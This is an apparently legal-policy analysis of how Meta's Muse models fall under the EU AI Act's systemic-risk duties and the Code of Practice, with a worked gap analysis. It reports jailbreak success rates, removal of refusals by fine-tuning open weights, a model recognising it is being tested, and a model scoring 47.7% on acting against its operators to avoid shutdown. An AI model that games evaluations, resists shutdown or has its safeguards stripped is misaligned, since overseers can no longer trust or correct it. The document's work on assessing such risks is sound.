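| Muse Spark (8 April 2026) | Closed | Undisclosed; probably over 10²⁵ (inferred) | By 7 December 2026 at the latest, in the Muse agent | Article 53 from EU release; probably Article 55 too (inferred) |
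| Muse Spark 1.3 (2 September 2026) | Closed | Undisclosed; probably over 10²⁵ (inferred) | Unconfirmed; sold through Meta's API and its coding tool | Same as Muse Spark if both come from one pre-training run (inferred) |
| Muse Wonder (12 October 2026) | Closed | Undisclosed; almost certainly over 10²⁵ (inferred) | Unconfirmed; sold through Meta's API and its coding tool | Articles 53 and 55 from EU release (inferred) |
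| Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | Open, with commercial limits | Undisclosed; near or over 10²⁵ (inferred) | Since release, through download sites and a Dutch hosting company (inferred) | All of Article 53 from release; probably Article 55 too (inferred) |

Some of these rows may describe a single model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta was still planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in September, so Muse Spark Open is probably that version with extra safety training. If the whole Spark series comes from one pre-training run, the Commission will give the series one classification, and Meta cannot treat the open version more lightly than the closed ones.

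Meta could contest the classification, but its public claim to have reached the AI frontier would make this difficult. Its case was strongest for the first Muse Spark, which scored 52 on an index where the leaders scored 57, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Since then, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has called version 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and presented Muse Wonder as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. The Rundown's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the larger variant, Muse Wonder Full, ranks ahead of the other listed models on two tests in Meta's own scorecard.

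The open-source exemption is unlikely to help either. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the exemption rewards Meta's policy of opening weaker models and keeping the strongest closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, likewise treats the new model as benefiting from the exemption. Both mention that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, but neither checks whether the licence meets its terms. Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. If others must pay or ask permission, the licence fails the Commission's test regardless of the model's training compute.

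Glimmer has a much better claim. It is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark and released in August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The remaining doubt is whether the Commission would treat it as a separate model, since the Guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

Given these dates, Meta's refusal to sign is more serious now than it was in July 2025. Meta then had until August 2027 to bring every model it had on the EU market into compliance. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta says it trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the systemic risk threshold. Meta could refuse to sign and still have two years to prepare its alternative evidence for these models. If it had kept building on the same pre-training runs, later versions would have had the same deadline. Instead,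 it rebuilt its models from scratch, and the new ones don't get the transitional period. At least one model it now has on the EU market probably carries systemic risk, and the Commission can already impose fines, so Meta needs that evidence now.

### Keeping a model out of the EU

A provider can also avoid the duties by not offering a model in the EU. Meta has partly done this with Llama 4. Its acceptable use policy withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction covers every Llama 4 model, since all of them are multimodal. Meta had already applied it in September 2024 to the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, almost a year before the Act's duties began, so the duties are probably not the only reason for it.

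The policy makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. A software company in Berlin may not build on Llama 4, but its staff may use an American app that does. Because of this exception, Llama 4 probably doesn't meet the European Commission's condition for releasing a developer from the provider's duties. The developer must have excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use of the model in products meant for the EU market. If it has done so and another company still sells such a product in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

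Meta could argue that Llama 4 was never on the EU market. If that is right, Meta has no duties for the model today, but it also can't rely on the August 2027 deadline and would have to comply immediately if it brought the model to the EU later.

Meta delayed Muse's European launch but did not refuse to launch there. The Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks such as booking a trip, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached the UK in late November and the EU on 7 December. The UK is not subject to the AI Act and waited almost as long, so the delay is weak evidence that the Act was the cause. Faisal reports that the agent runs on Muse Spark. Meta plans to add Muse Wonder, starting with subscribers. If European subscribers are included, Muse Wonder will enter the EU market then, unless it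 has already done so through the API.

A provider that leaves voice or image input out of its European app still has all of the duties, because they apply to the model. Keeping the model out of Europe entirely would be hard for a company like Meta, which would have to exclude it from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp there and probably from the internal systems that run them.

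## What counts as adequate for a model with systemic risk

Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, and the Muse Spark models probably do too, so Meta needs evidence that satisfies Article 55. How good the evidence has to be depends on the word "adequate" in Article 55(2), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Under that provision, a provider that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

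### The meaning of "adequate"

The provider must demonstrate to the Commission that its means of compliance are adequate. A company with good safeguards but poor records can therefore fail. It is less clear whether the provider also bears the burden of proof when the Commission seeks to fine it, and no court has decided the point. In competition law, the Commission must prove an infringement before it fines a company, and a provider would argue for the same rule here. The Commission could reply that failing to demonstrate compliance is already a breach of Article 55(2).

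The Act does not define "adequate". The Commission has suggested that providers make their case with a gap analysis, but has given no criteria for judging one. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a note by the law firm BCLP, quotes the AI Office's promise of a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach. This describes how the Office intends to act but does not specify what it will accept.

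The closest thing to a criterion for adequacy is the test for codes of practice in Article 56. A code should cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and its risk measures should be "proportionate to the risks" and reflect the severity and probability of those risks. It would be odd to hold one company's measures to a stricter test than the Code had to pass. On this reading, a provider's own means are adequate if they cover every duty in Article 55(1) and are proportionate to the model's risks.

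A non-signatory's measures do not have to match the Code's one for one. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes non-signatories as having to demonstrate "equivalent safeguards", but the Act requires equivalence only of providers that depart from common specifications, which Article 41 allows the Commission to write when the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver. Those providers must justify that their own solutions comply "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The legislators could have used the same wording in Article 55, but they wrote "adequate".

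The Digital Omnibus also defines "adequate", but for a different rule, which bans AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that Parliament adopted in June 2026. Under its recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable misuse. The recital has no direct authority over Article 55, but a provider that can show current methods, measured results and tests against people trying to get round the safeguards can cite the legislators' own definition in support.

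### What each route is worth in law

| Route | Legal effect | What the provider must show | Open today for Article 55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | That it complies with the standard | No, none exists |
| Common specifications | The same presumption | That it complies with them, or that its own solution is at least equivalent | No, the Commission must first have requested a standard |
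| The Code | The provider may rely on it, without a presumption | That it carries out the Code's measures | Yes, until a standard is published |
| The provider's own means | None | That its measures are adequate and that it carries them out | Yes |

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on standards. Signatories of the Code do not get this presumption, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* predicted in early 2025 that they would. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and rules out a presumption.

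The legislators gave this limited effect as their reason for abolishing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Recital 41 also confirms that providers can rely on a code assessed as adequate, even though Article 55(2) still has the word "approved". (The June text of the recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but it must mean Article 55(2).) The Omnibus also moved the assessment of codes from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, but the Commission's power to impose common rules still depends on the AI Office finding a code inadequate.

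In law, then, signatories and non-signatories are closer than the debate about signing suggests, since neither starts with a presumption in its favour.

### No standard before 2030, perhaps

A harmonised standard would let Meta gain a presumption of conformity without signing the Code, but none is close. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. Bertuzzi thought the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, and that by then advances in technology might have made the standards less relevant.

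The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has requested them in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and they are late. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). One measure was a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

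Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including standards for the duties of model providers "as applicable". Osborne Clarke finds it unclear whether the Omnibus replaced the whole paragraph, which would have deleted this requirement. The text Parliament adopted only adds a subparagraph, so the requirement most likely survives, though "as applicable" gives the Commission some room to wait.

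A non-signatory cannot use the missing standard as an excuse. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards were late, but they did not postpone those for general-purpose models, presumably because the Code could serve in place of a standard. If Bertuzzi's date is right, a company that stays outside the Code will have to defend its own means of compliance through several generations of models.

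### Evaluation and adversarial testing

The Commission has not published a decision on any of the four duties in Article 55(1), so any view of what would satisfy them is an interpretation of the text.

Point (a) requires model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks. The requirements to be standardised and to be state of the art can conflict, because the best tests for dangerous capabilities are often new and specific to one company. Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, eases this conflict by allowing evaluation methods other than public ones, as long as the provider describes its criteria, its metrics and how it finds the model's limitations.

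Convincing evidence would let an outside expert repeat the test or at least see where it might have gone wrong. For each risk, the provider would record:

- the exact version of the model and how it differs from the released one;
- the tools, prompts and number of attempts the testers gave it;
- the result that would have counted as dangerous, fixed before testing;
- the full results, with a human or earlier model for comparison;
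- what the adversarial testers managed to break, and what the company changed afterwards.

The Act leaves outside testing optional, but a provider that has to prove its case has an obvious reason to use it anyway.

High scores in mathematics or coding would not be enough, because they measure ability rather than danger. A refusal rate would not be enough on its own either. If a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, the provider still needs to know how much help the model gives in the other 1% of cases, and what it can do once somebody has found a way past the refusals. A few paragraphs in a model card saying that testers found no serious problems would probably fail too, because they report a conclusion without documenting the tests behind it.

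### Assessing and mitigating systemic risk

Point (b) is the broadest duty. The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the "development, the placing on the ..." of the model. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. No safeguard removes a risk completely, so every provider has to decide how much mitigation is enough and explain why.

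Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, another law firm's note, explains that a signatory to the Code must show why its model's systemic risks are acceptable, with a clear understanding of each risk and the safeguards against it. The signatory must also reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A non-signatory can choose another method and timetable, but it will struggle to justify having no method or timetable.

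The provider's evidence should link the model's risks to the decision to release it. If tests show that a model can find and exploit software flaws, the provider should document its estimate of who could use that ability and against what, which safeguards are in place, how well they held up under attack, and how much risk remains. It should also record who accepted the remaining risk and when. That date should be before the release, because an assessment written afterwards cannot have influenced the decision.

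Many companies already have a safety framework, but submitting it unchanged might not be enough because it could cover too few risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a framework limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons meets only part of the duty unless the company explains why the other risks do not arise. A framework is also only a plan, and the Commission would want proof that the company applied it to this model.

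A non-signatory is not much worse off than a signatory when choosing safeguards. Soder and Prović observe that the Code calls for state-of-the-art mitigations without specifying which ones.

### Serious incidents

Point (c) requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, this definition does not cover the theft of a model's weights until somebody uses them to cause harm. A provider that did not report a theft for that reason would take a large risk for a small benefit.

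The article sets no deadline in days, but Article 73 gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Omnibus, companies that build high-risk systems on their own models will generally send those reports to the AI Office too. It would be hard to persuade the same office that incidents involving a more dangerous model can be reported more slowly. A company that adopted the Article 73 deadlines for its models would therefore have a defensible rule that doesn't rely on the Code.

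The provider also needs a contact point where users and outside researchers can report incidents, contracts that require business customers to pass on what they learn, and staff who watch for public reports. A log should show when each report came in, who judged its seriousness, and the reasons for that judgment. An empty log proves little unless the provider can show that it would have heard about an incident. A procedure that counts time toward the reporting deadline only after engineers have confirmed the cause would probably be inadequate, since confirmation can take months.

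Non-signatories file these reports the same way signatories do. The European Commission lists the reports among the documents all providers should submit, separately from those that belong to the Code.

### Cybersecurity

Point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 indicates that the legislators were worried about accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks, and people circumventing safety measures. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, with controls on digital and physical access.

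Whether a model's security is adequate depends on who might attack it. Defences that stop an ordinary criminal group may not stop a foreign intelligence service or an employee with legitimate access, and a more capable model has to be protected against stronger attackers. To make a persuasive case, a company would name the attackers it intends to stop and explain why it chose them. It would also report how many people can copy the weights, how their access is controlled, and what happened when an outside team tried to steal the weights.

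Certificates are of limited help in demonstrating compliance. Under Article 42, a high-risk AI system with certain EU cybersecurity certificates is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Article 55 contains no such presumption for certificates. The Commission is also wary of general certificates for AI management. It notes in its FAQ that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk AI. A certificate that covers the company's office network but not the data centre holding the model's weights would be even weaker evidence.

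### When anyone can download the weights

All four duties become harder to meet when a provider publishes the weights. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can't apply these safeguards to copies running on other people's computers. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing.

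This further training takes little compute. By the Commission's formula, fine-tuning a model with 42 billion active parameters, such as Muse Spark Open, on 10 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, somebody who modifies a model with systemic risk becomes a provider with all the systemic-risk duties if the modification uses about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of that, so the person who removes the safeguards remains outside Chapter V, and only the original provider can be held responsible for the risk.

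An open-weight provider could find some support in recital 12 of the Omnibus. Under the recital, only providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, are expected to track misuse. The recital also allows for open-source release in judging how a provider corrects problems, and safeguards must withstand only circumvention that is possible "without significant technical modification". A provider might argue that fine-tuning is a significant modification and therefore not its responsibility.

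The argument works for monitoring and account bans, because the Commission can hardly fault a company for lacking tools that its form of release makes impossible. The argument is weak for fine-tuning, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the use of the model and has no exception for modified copies. Anyone who publishes weights knows that people will modify them, and allowing this is one of the main reasons for publishing them.

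The provider should therefore test the model in the form a determined attacker would use. This means removing a copy's refusals, training it on material from the dangerous field, giving it good tools and measuring what it can do. If the modified copy still offers little help with a task such as making a pathogen, the provider has a strong case without further safeguards for that risk. If it offers substantial help, more refusal training will not make the case adequate. The provider could instead retrain the model from scratch without the dangerous material, or keep the model on its own servers.

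If Meta's case for Muse Spark Open relied mainly on the model's extra safety training, it would depend on the safeguard that users can most easily remove. Tests on copies of the model without that training would be much better evidence.

A provider might also argue that its release adds little risk because equally capable weights are already available, and Chinese developers do offer stronger open models. The Commission should consider this when judging the size of the risk, but the argument cannot replace an assessment. If every developer relied on it, each could release a slightly more capable model than the last, and none would be responsible for the total increase in risk. The provider must also compare models on specific dangerous tasks, since a model that is weaker overall may be better at one of them.

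The assessment also has to be complete before release, because the company cannot recall the weights once others have copied them, and a corrected version protects only the people who install it. The assessment should allow for later improvements in tools and fine-tuning methods. The record of the release decision is therefore central evidence. It should show which alternatives the company considered, such as API access or a trial with selected researchers, and what test result would have stopped publication. Meta's choice to keep Muse Wonder closed could help its case if internal records show that risk, and not only commercial interest, was a reason.

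The two remaining duties, on security and incidents, still apply but take a different form. Security matters most before publication, because a thief who takes the weights early could release them before the company decides whether to. Soder and Prović describe the Code's security measures as aimed at unreleased weights. The provider cannot see how people use their copies of the model, so it will depend on hosting companies, download sites and researchers to tell it about incidents. It should arrange this before release, when it can still set conditions for the companies that host the model.

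### Is the Code the yardstick for everyone?

The lawyers Scannell and Moore question how voluntary the Code is. Soder and Prović come close to agreeing, calling its procedures "quasi-binding" for any company that wants access to the EU market. The Commission's advice supports these doubts, since the gap analysis it suggests is a comparison with the Code. A company that refused to sign would therefore still spend much of its effort writing about the Code.

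The law supports the view that companies can comply without matching the Code. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, so not following it is a poor basis for proving a breach. The European Commission also mentions the gap analysis only as an example, introducing it with "for instance". Most importantly, the legislators gave up the power to extend the Code to everyone, known as general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared this power to German labour law, under which the state can make a collective agreement binding on a whole sector, and described it as a way to put pressure on companies that strategically refused to sign.

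The Code is the usual point of comparison, but it is not the legal standard. If a provider omits one of the Code's measures, the Commission still has to link the omission to a duty in Article 55 and cannot simply cite the Code. The provider should nevertheless expect the AI Office to ask about every omission, because the Code is the only detailed list of measures that the Commission has found adequate.

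The Code could still gain legal force indirectly, through the words "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large Western developers have promised to evaluate their models as the Code prescribes. If they keep that promise for several years, their methods will become the state of the art, and Meta will have to match them or show that its own are as good. The article's other duties, on risk, incidents and cybersecurity, do not contain the phrase, so a non-signatory has more freedom to argue for a different approach to them.

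## Writing the gap analysis: a worked comparison with the Code

The European Commission does not prescribe a format for the gap analysis it suggests to non-signatories. A workable form has a row for each of the Code's measures and five columns:

- the Code's measure, with its number;
- the provider's own measure, with the document that contains it;
- dated evidence that the provider applied its measure to the model in question;
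- the difference between the two measures;
- the reason the provider still meets its duty, citing the relevant point of Article 55(1).

The provider's measure and the evidence belong in separate columns, since a policy only states what the provider plans to do. The reason is the most important entry, and it should rest on the Act, since the Code is not the legal standard. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter describe it as specifying "a way of complying" with the duties for models with systemic risk, which allows for other ways.

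A company can start from published resources. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains each measure in simple terms. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released an example safety framework into the public domain. The framework draws mainly on the Code, though METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

### The ten commitments

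The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) follows the order in which a company would do the work.

**Commitment 1** is to write a safety framework. The signatory must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before that model enters the EU market. The framework sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and a forecast of when the signatory's models will reach the next tier. It also sets the points during development when the signatory runs quick extra tests. The signatory reviews the framework at least every 12 months and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of each version within five business days.

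**Commitment 2** is to identify the systemic risks. As CSET explains, every signatory must assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- cyber offence, which METR describes as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
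- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and describe how each risk could lead to harm.

**Commitment 3** is to analyse each risk, which involves testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. **Commitment 4** is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and leave a safety margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before proceeding.

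**Commitment 5** covers safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. **Commitment 6** covers theft of the model. The signatory sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outside groups and insiders, and chooses protections to match. A model is exempt from this commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

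Under Commitment 7, a signatory should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model enters the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version first. The signatory normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

**Commitment 8** covers responsibility within the company. The European Commission lists four roles that a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

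**Commitment 9** sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The first report is due within:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious security breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the signatory then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. It keeps the records for at least five years. The European Commission has published a template for incident reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*).

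**Commitment 10** requires signatories to keep detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports where necessary.

### Meta's public documents

Meta has not published a gap analysis, and outsiders don't know whether it has sent one to the AI Office. They can still draft much of one from Meta's published safety framework and model reports, but confidential evidence could make the gaps look larger or smaller.

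The current framework is version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, which replaced a version from February 2025. It is stricter in one important respect. Meta used to treat a model as high-risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now does so if the model could "substantially contribute" to one. Other changes made the framework less strict. Meta was previously required to stop developing a model at the highest tier, "critical", but the framework now calls for developing it with mitigations.

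Parts of Meta's framework closely resemble the Code, which Meta refused to sign. Meta promises to update the framework once a year, and earlier if it has good reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that Meta has not followed it. The Code's rule on reviews is almost the same, so Meta evidently did not object to this measure.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on 28 April. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone trying to make them. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and considered the model fit for release. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigns the same risk levels to a version that reasons for longer and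 coordinates several agents. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 also reached "high risk" before safeguards.

Muse Wonder needs a separate gap analysis. Meta says in its announcement that Muse Wonder is built on a larger base model than Muse Spark, so the Commission would almost certainly treat it as a new model. The announcement links to a report on Muse Wonder's evaluations, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers its safeguards. Muse Spark is the better worked example because Meta already offers it in the EU as part of the Muse agent.

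In the table, "matched" means Meta has a measure of the same kind as the Code's. "Met differently" means Meta uses a different kind of measure, which may or may not be good enough.

| Commitment | Meta's measure | Main difference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Version 2 of its framework, with a review at least every 12 months | No forecast of when models will reach the next tier | Matched |
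| 2. Identifying risks | Threat scenarios for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological risks only under study | Without public evidence for manipulation |
| 3. Analysing risks | Capability tests, expert attacks on the model and some outside testing | Catastrophic-risk tests cover only Meta's three areas | Matched in those areas |
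| 4. Accepting risks | Three tiers; release only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower" | Several key terms are not measurable | Met differently |
| 5. Safety safeguards | Refusals, misuse detection and monitoring of users | Same kind of safeguards, with mixed results under attack | Matched |
| 6. Security | A baseline of controls against "internal and external threat actors" | The framework does not specify how capable these attackers are | Met differently |
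| 7. Model Reports | Public preparedness reports | No fixed deadline or six-monthly update | Met differently |
| 8. Responsibility | Named executives, internal review and board oversight | The same executives can rate a model's risk and approve its release | Matched |
| 9. Serious incidents | An incident response programme | No deadlines in the framework | Without public evidence |
| 10. Records and publication | Publishes its framework and long model reports | No retention period in the framework | Matched on publication; without public evidence on records |

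The match on Commitment 3 includes the contested measure on outside evaluators. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, examined Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta followed up and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. A gap analysis should include an awkward result like this, together with the follow-up, because the AI Office can read about it anyway.

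Meta's documented governance appears to meet Commitment 8. Its chief AI officer oversees the whole process, and a director of alignment and risk carries it out. Either can approve a release. An internal governance team reviews their practices, which roughly corresponds to the Code's assurance role. The AI Office might still ask how independent that team is, since the chief AI officer also promotes the models in public.

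A lack of public detail about Meta's security proves little, because no company should publish a full account of how it guards its model weights. Meta could give the AI Office a confidential annex listing the attackers it plans for. It could also apply the Code's security exemption to the first Muse Spark if it can show that Muse Spark Open or another downloadable model is more capable.

### A different measure that probably suffices

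Meta's public reports are a plausible substitute for the Model Reports in Commitment 7. For Muse Spark, the row could read:

- **The Code's measure:** give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, with a short extension if necessary, and update it regularly.
- **Meta's measure:** publish a preparedness report for each major release and update it when the risk assessment materially changes.
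- **Evidence:** the report of 28 April 2026, with test results, safeguards, the reasons for release and the outside testing.
- **Difference:** Meta may redact the public version, sets no deadline in days and does not update the report every six months.
- **Reason:** Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require Meta to evaluate the model, document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate risks. They do not prescribe a report in the Code's format.

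This is a strong argument because anyone can check the substance. The report compares Muse Spark with competing models and includes tests on which Muse Spark did badly, which a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left out. For example, attackers who adapted their approach over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

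The report's timing is a manageable weakness. Meta published it 20 days (14 business days) after the launch, which would be within the Code's extension if the launch had included the EU and Meta had supplied an interim report. The AI Office will mainly want to know whether Meta completed the assessment before release. A report published afterwards doesn't prove this, so Meta should attach the dated internal decision to release the model and the test results available that day. It should also offer the AI Office an unredacted copy of the report.

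The missing six-monthly update is harder to defend. Assessing risk is a continuous duty, and people may find new ways to misuse a model even if its developer doesn't change it. Meta could promise to check every six months whether the assessment still holds and to record the result, even when it sees no need for a new report.

### A difference that Meta can't explain away

Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap in Meta's public documents. If Meta relied on those documents alone, the row would look like this:

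- **The Code's measure:** assess harmful manipulation as one of the four mandatory risks.
- **Meta's measure:** a threat scenario for large-scale fraud and scams, and unspecified safety processes outside the framework.
- **Evidence:** tests of Muse Spark's ability to deceive people in social engineering, which means tricking them into giving up money or information, and of its refusal to help with this.
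- **Difference:** no scenario, threshold or release decision for political or other large-scale manipulation.
- **Reason:** the framework covers only catastrophes that are plausible, new, and immediate or impossible to reverse.

Meta's criteria make sense for a document about sudden catastrophes. The framework acknowledges that serious harms can also "unfold gradually" and leaves these to other processes. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole and does not require the harm to be sudden, and recital 110 mentions negative effects on democratic processes. The gap is therefore a problem under the Act itself, not just under the Code.

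The fraud tests do not fill the gap either. Muse Spark refused 99.9% of requests for help with social engineering, which is good evidence that it refuses people who openly ask for help with a scam. But someone running a manipulation campaign can instead ask for ordinary-looking messages, each adapted to a different voter. The model also scored higher on social engineering ability than the three open models Meta compared it with, so Meta can hardly argue that it is too weak to persuade anyone.

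The question is more pressing because Meta wants to bring its models to billions of people and promotes Muse Wonder's ability to remember details about a user across conversations. That memory could help a model find the argument most likely to persuade a particular person. If Meta's other safety processes mainly consist of moderating Facebook and Instagram, they won't catch text that someone generates through the API and posts elsewhere.

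To repair the row, Meta could run an experiment in which some people discuss a political question with the model and others read arguments written by humans, then compare how much each group changes its mind. A version that gives the model personal information about the participants would be especially relevant. Before running the experiment, Meta would need to decide what result would be unacceptable. It would also need to choose safeguards and record who accepted the remaining risk.

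A company can sometimes justify leaving out part of a risk, as the framework does with nuclear and radiological risks. Meta argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, and that expert knowledge from a model would not remove it. This is a reasonable argument for less testing, though it is weaker for radiological weapons, which need less specialised material. A short analysis by outside experts and a basic test of the model's knowledge might be enough. The framework has no comparable explanation for manipulation.

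### Claims without evidence

The row on serious incidents shows how easily a company can claim equivalence without proving it. In its framework, Meta describes a "comprehensive global incident response program" and promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate". If the gap analysis repeated this and called it equivalent to Commitment 9, the AI Office would still not know how soon Meta would report a death or a stolen model.

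Meta may well have a good internal procedure. To show this, the company could submit the procedure, including its deadlines, along with the incident log and the results of a drill in which staff had to classify and report an invented incident. Deadlines that differ from the Code's would be acceptable if Meta could defend them. Adopting the Code's deadlines would be simpler, and a company can do that without signing.

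### Thresholds that nobody can check

Some of Meta's thresholds are precise. If a model gets ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge and solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk of enabling major cyberattacks "moderate or lower". An outside expert could repeat the test and check whether Meta applied the rule correctly.

Other thresholds depend on judgment. Meta rates a model "high risk" if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and defines this as being "a material factor". Two competent reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets that description. At the critical tier, Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves open what level is acceptable. The gap analysis should translate such phrases into test results where possible, and otherwise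 name the person who decides whether the threshold is met.

A numerical limit is not always enough. Meta's framework gives an example limit for loss of control, which allows a model to score up to 50% on a test of whether it acts against its operators, for instance to avoid being shut down. Meta's Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit one day before it released Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the number before or after seeing the result. A dated internal record would settle this. Even if the record showed that Meta chose the limit first, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the limit is so high and whether 2.3 percentage points are an adequate safety margin.

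The limit for biological weapons raises a similar problem. In the framework's example, a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests in a test called BioTIER, but only 40% when attackers use common tricks to get round its refusals. A model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use these tricks and still pass. Muse Spark refused or responded safely to 98% of requests in the ordinary test, well above the required 80%. Meta's case would be stronger if it relied on those results and raised the limits.

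### Documents that lag behind the model

A gap analysis that is accurate when written can be wrong a few months later. Meta's April report assessed Muse Spark as the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta also tested the model as an agent, but presented the results as a baseline for the future because most of the attacks involved connected tools that users did not yet have.

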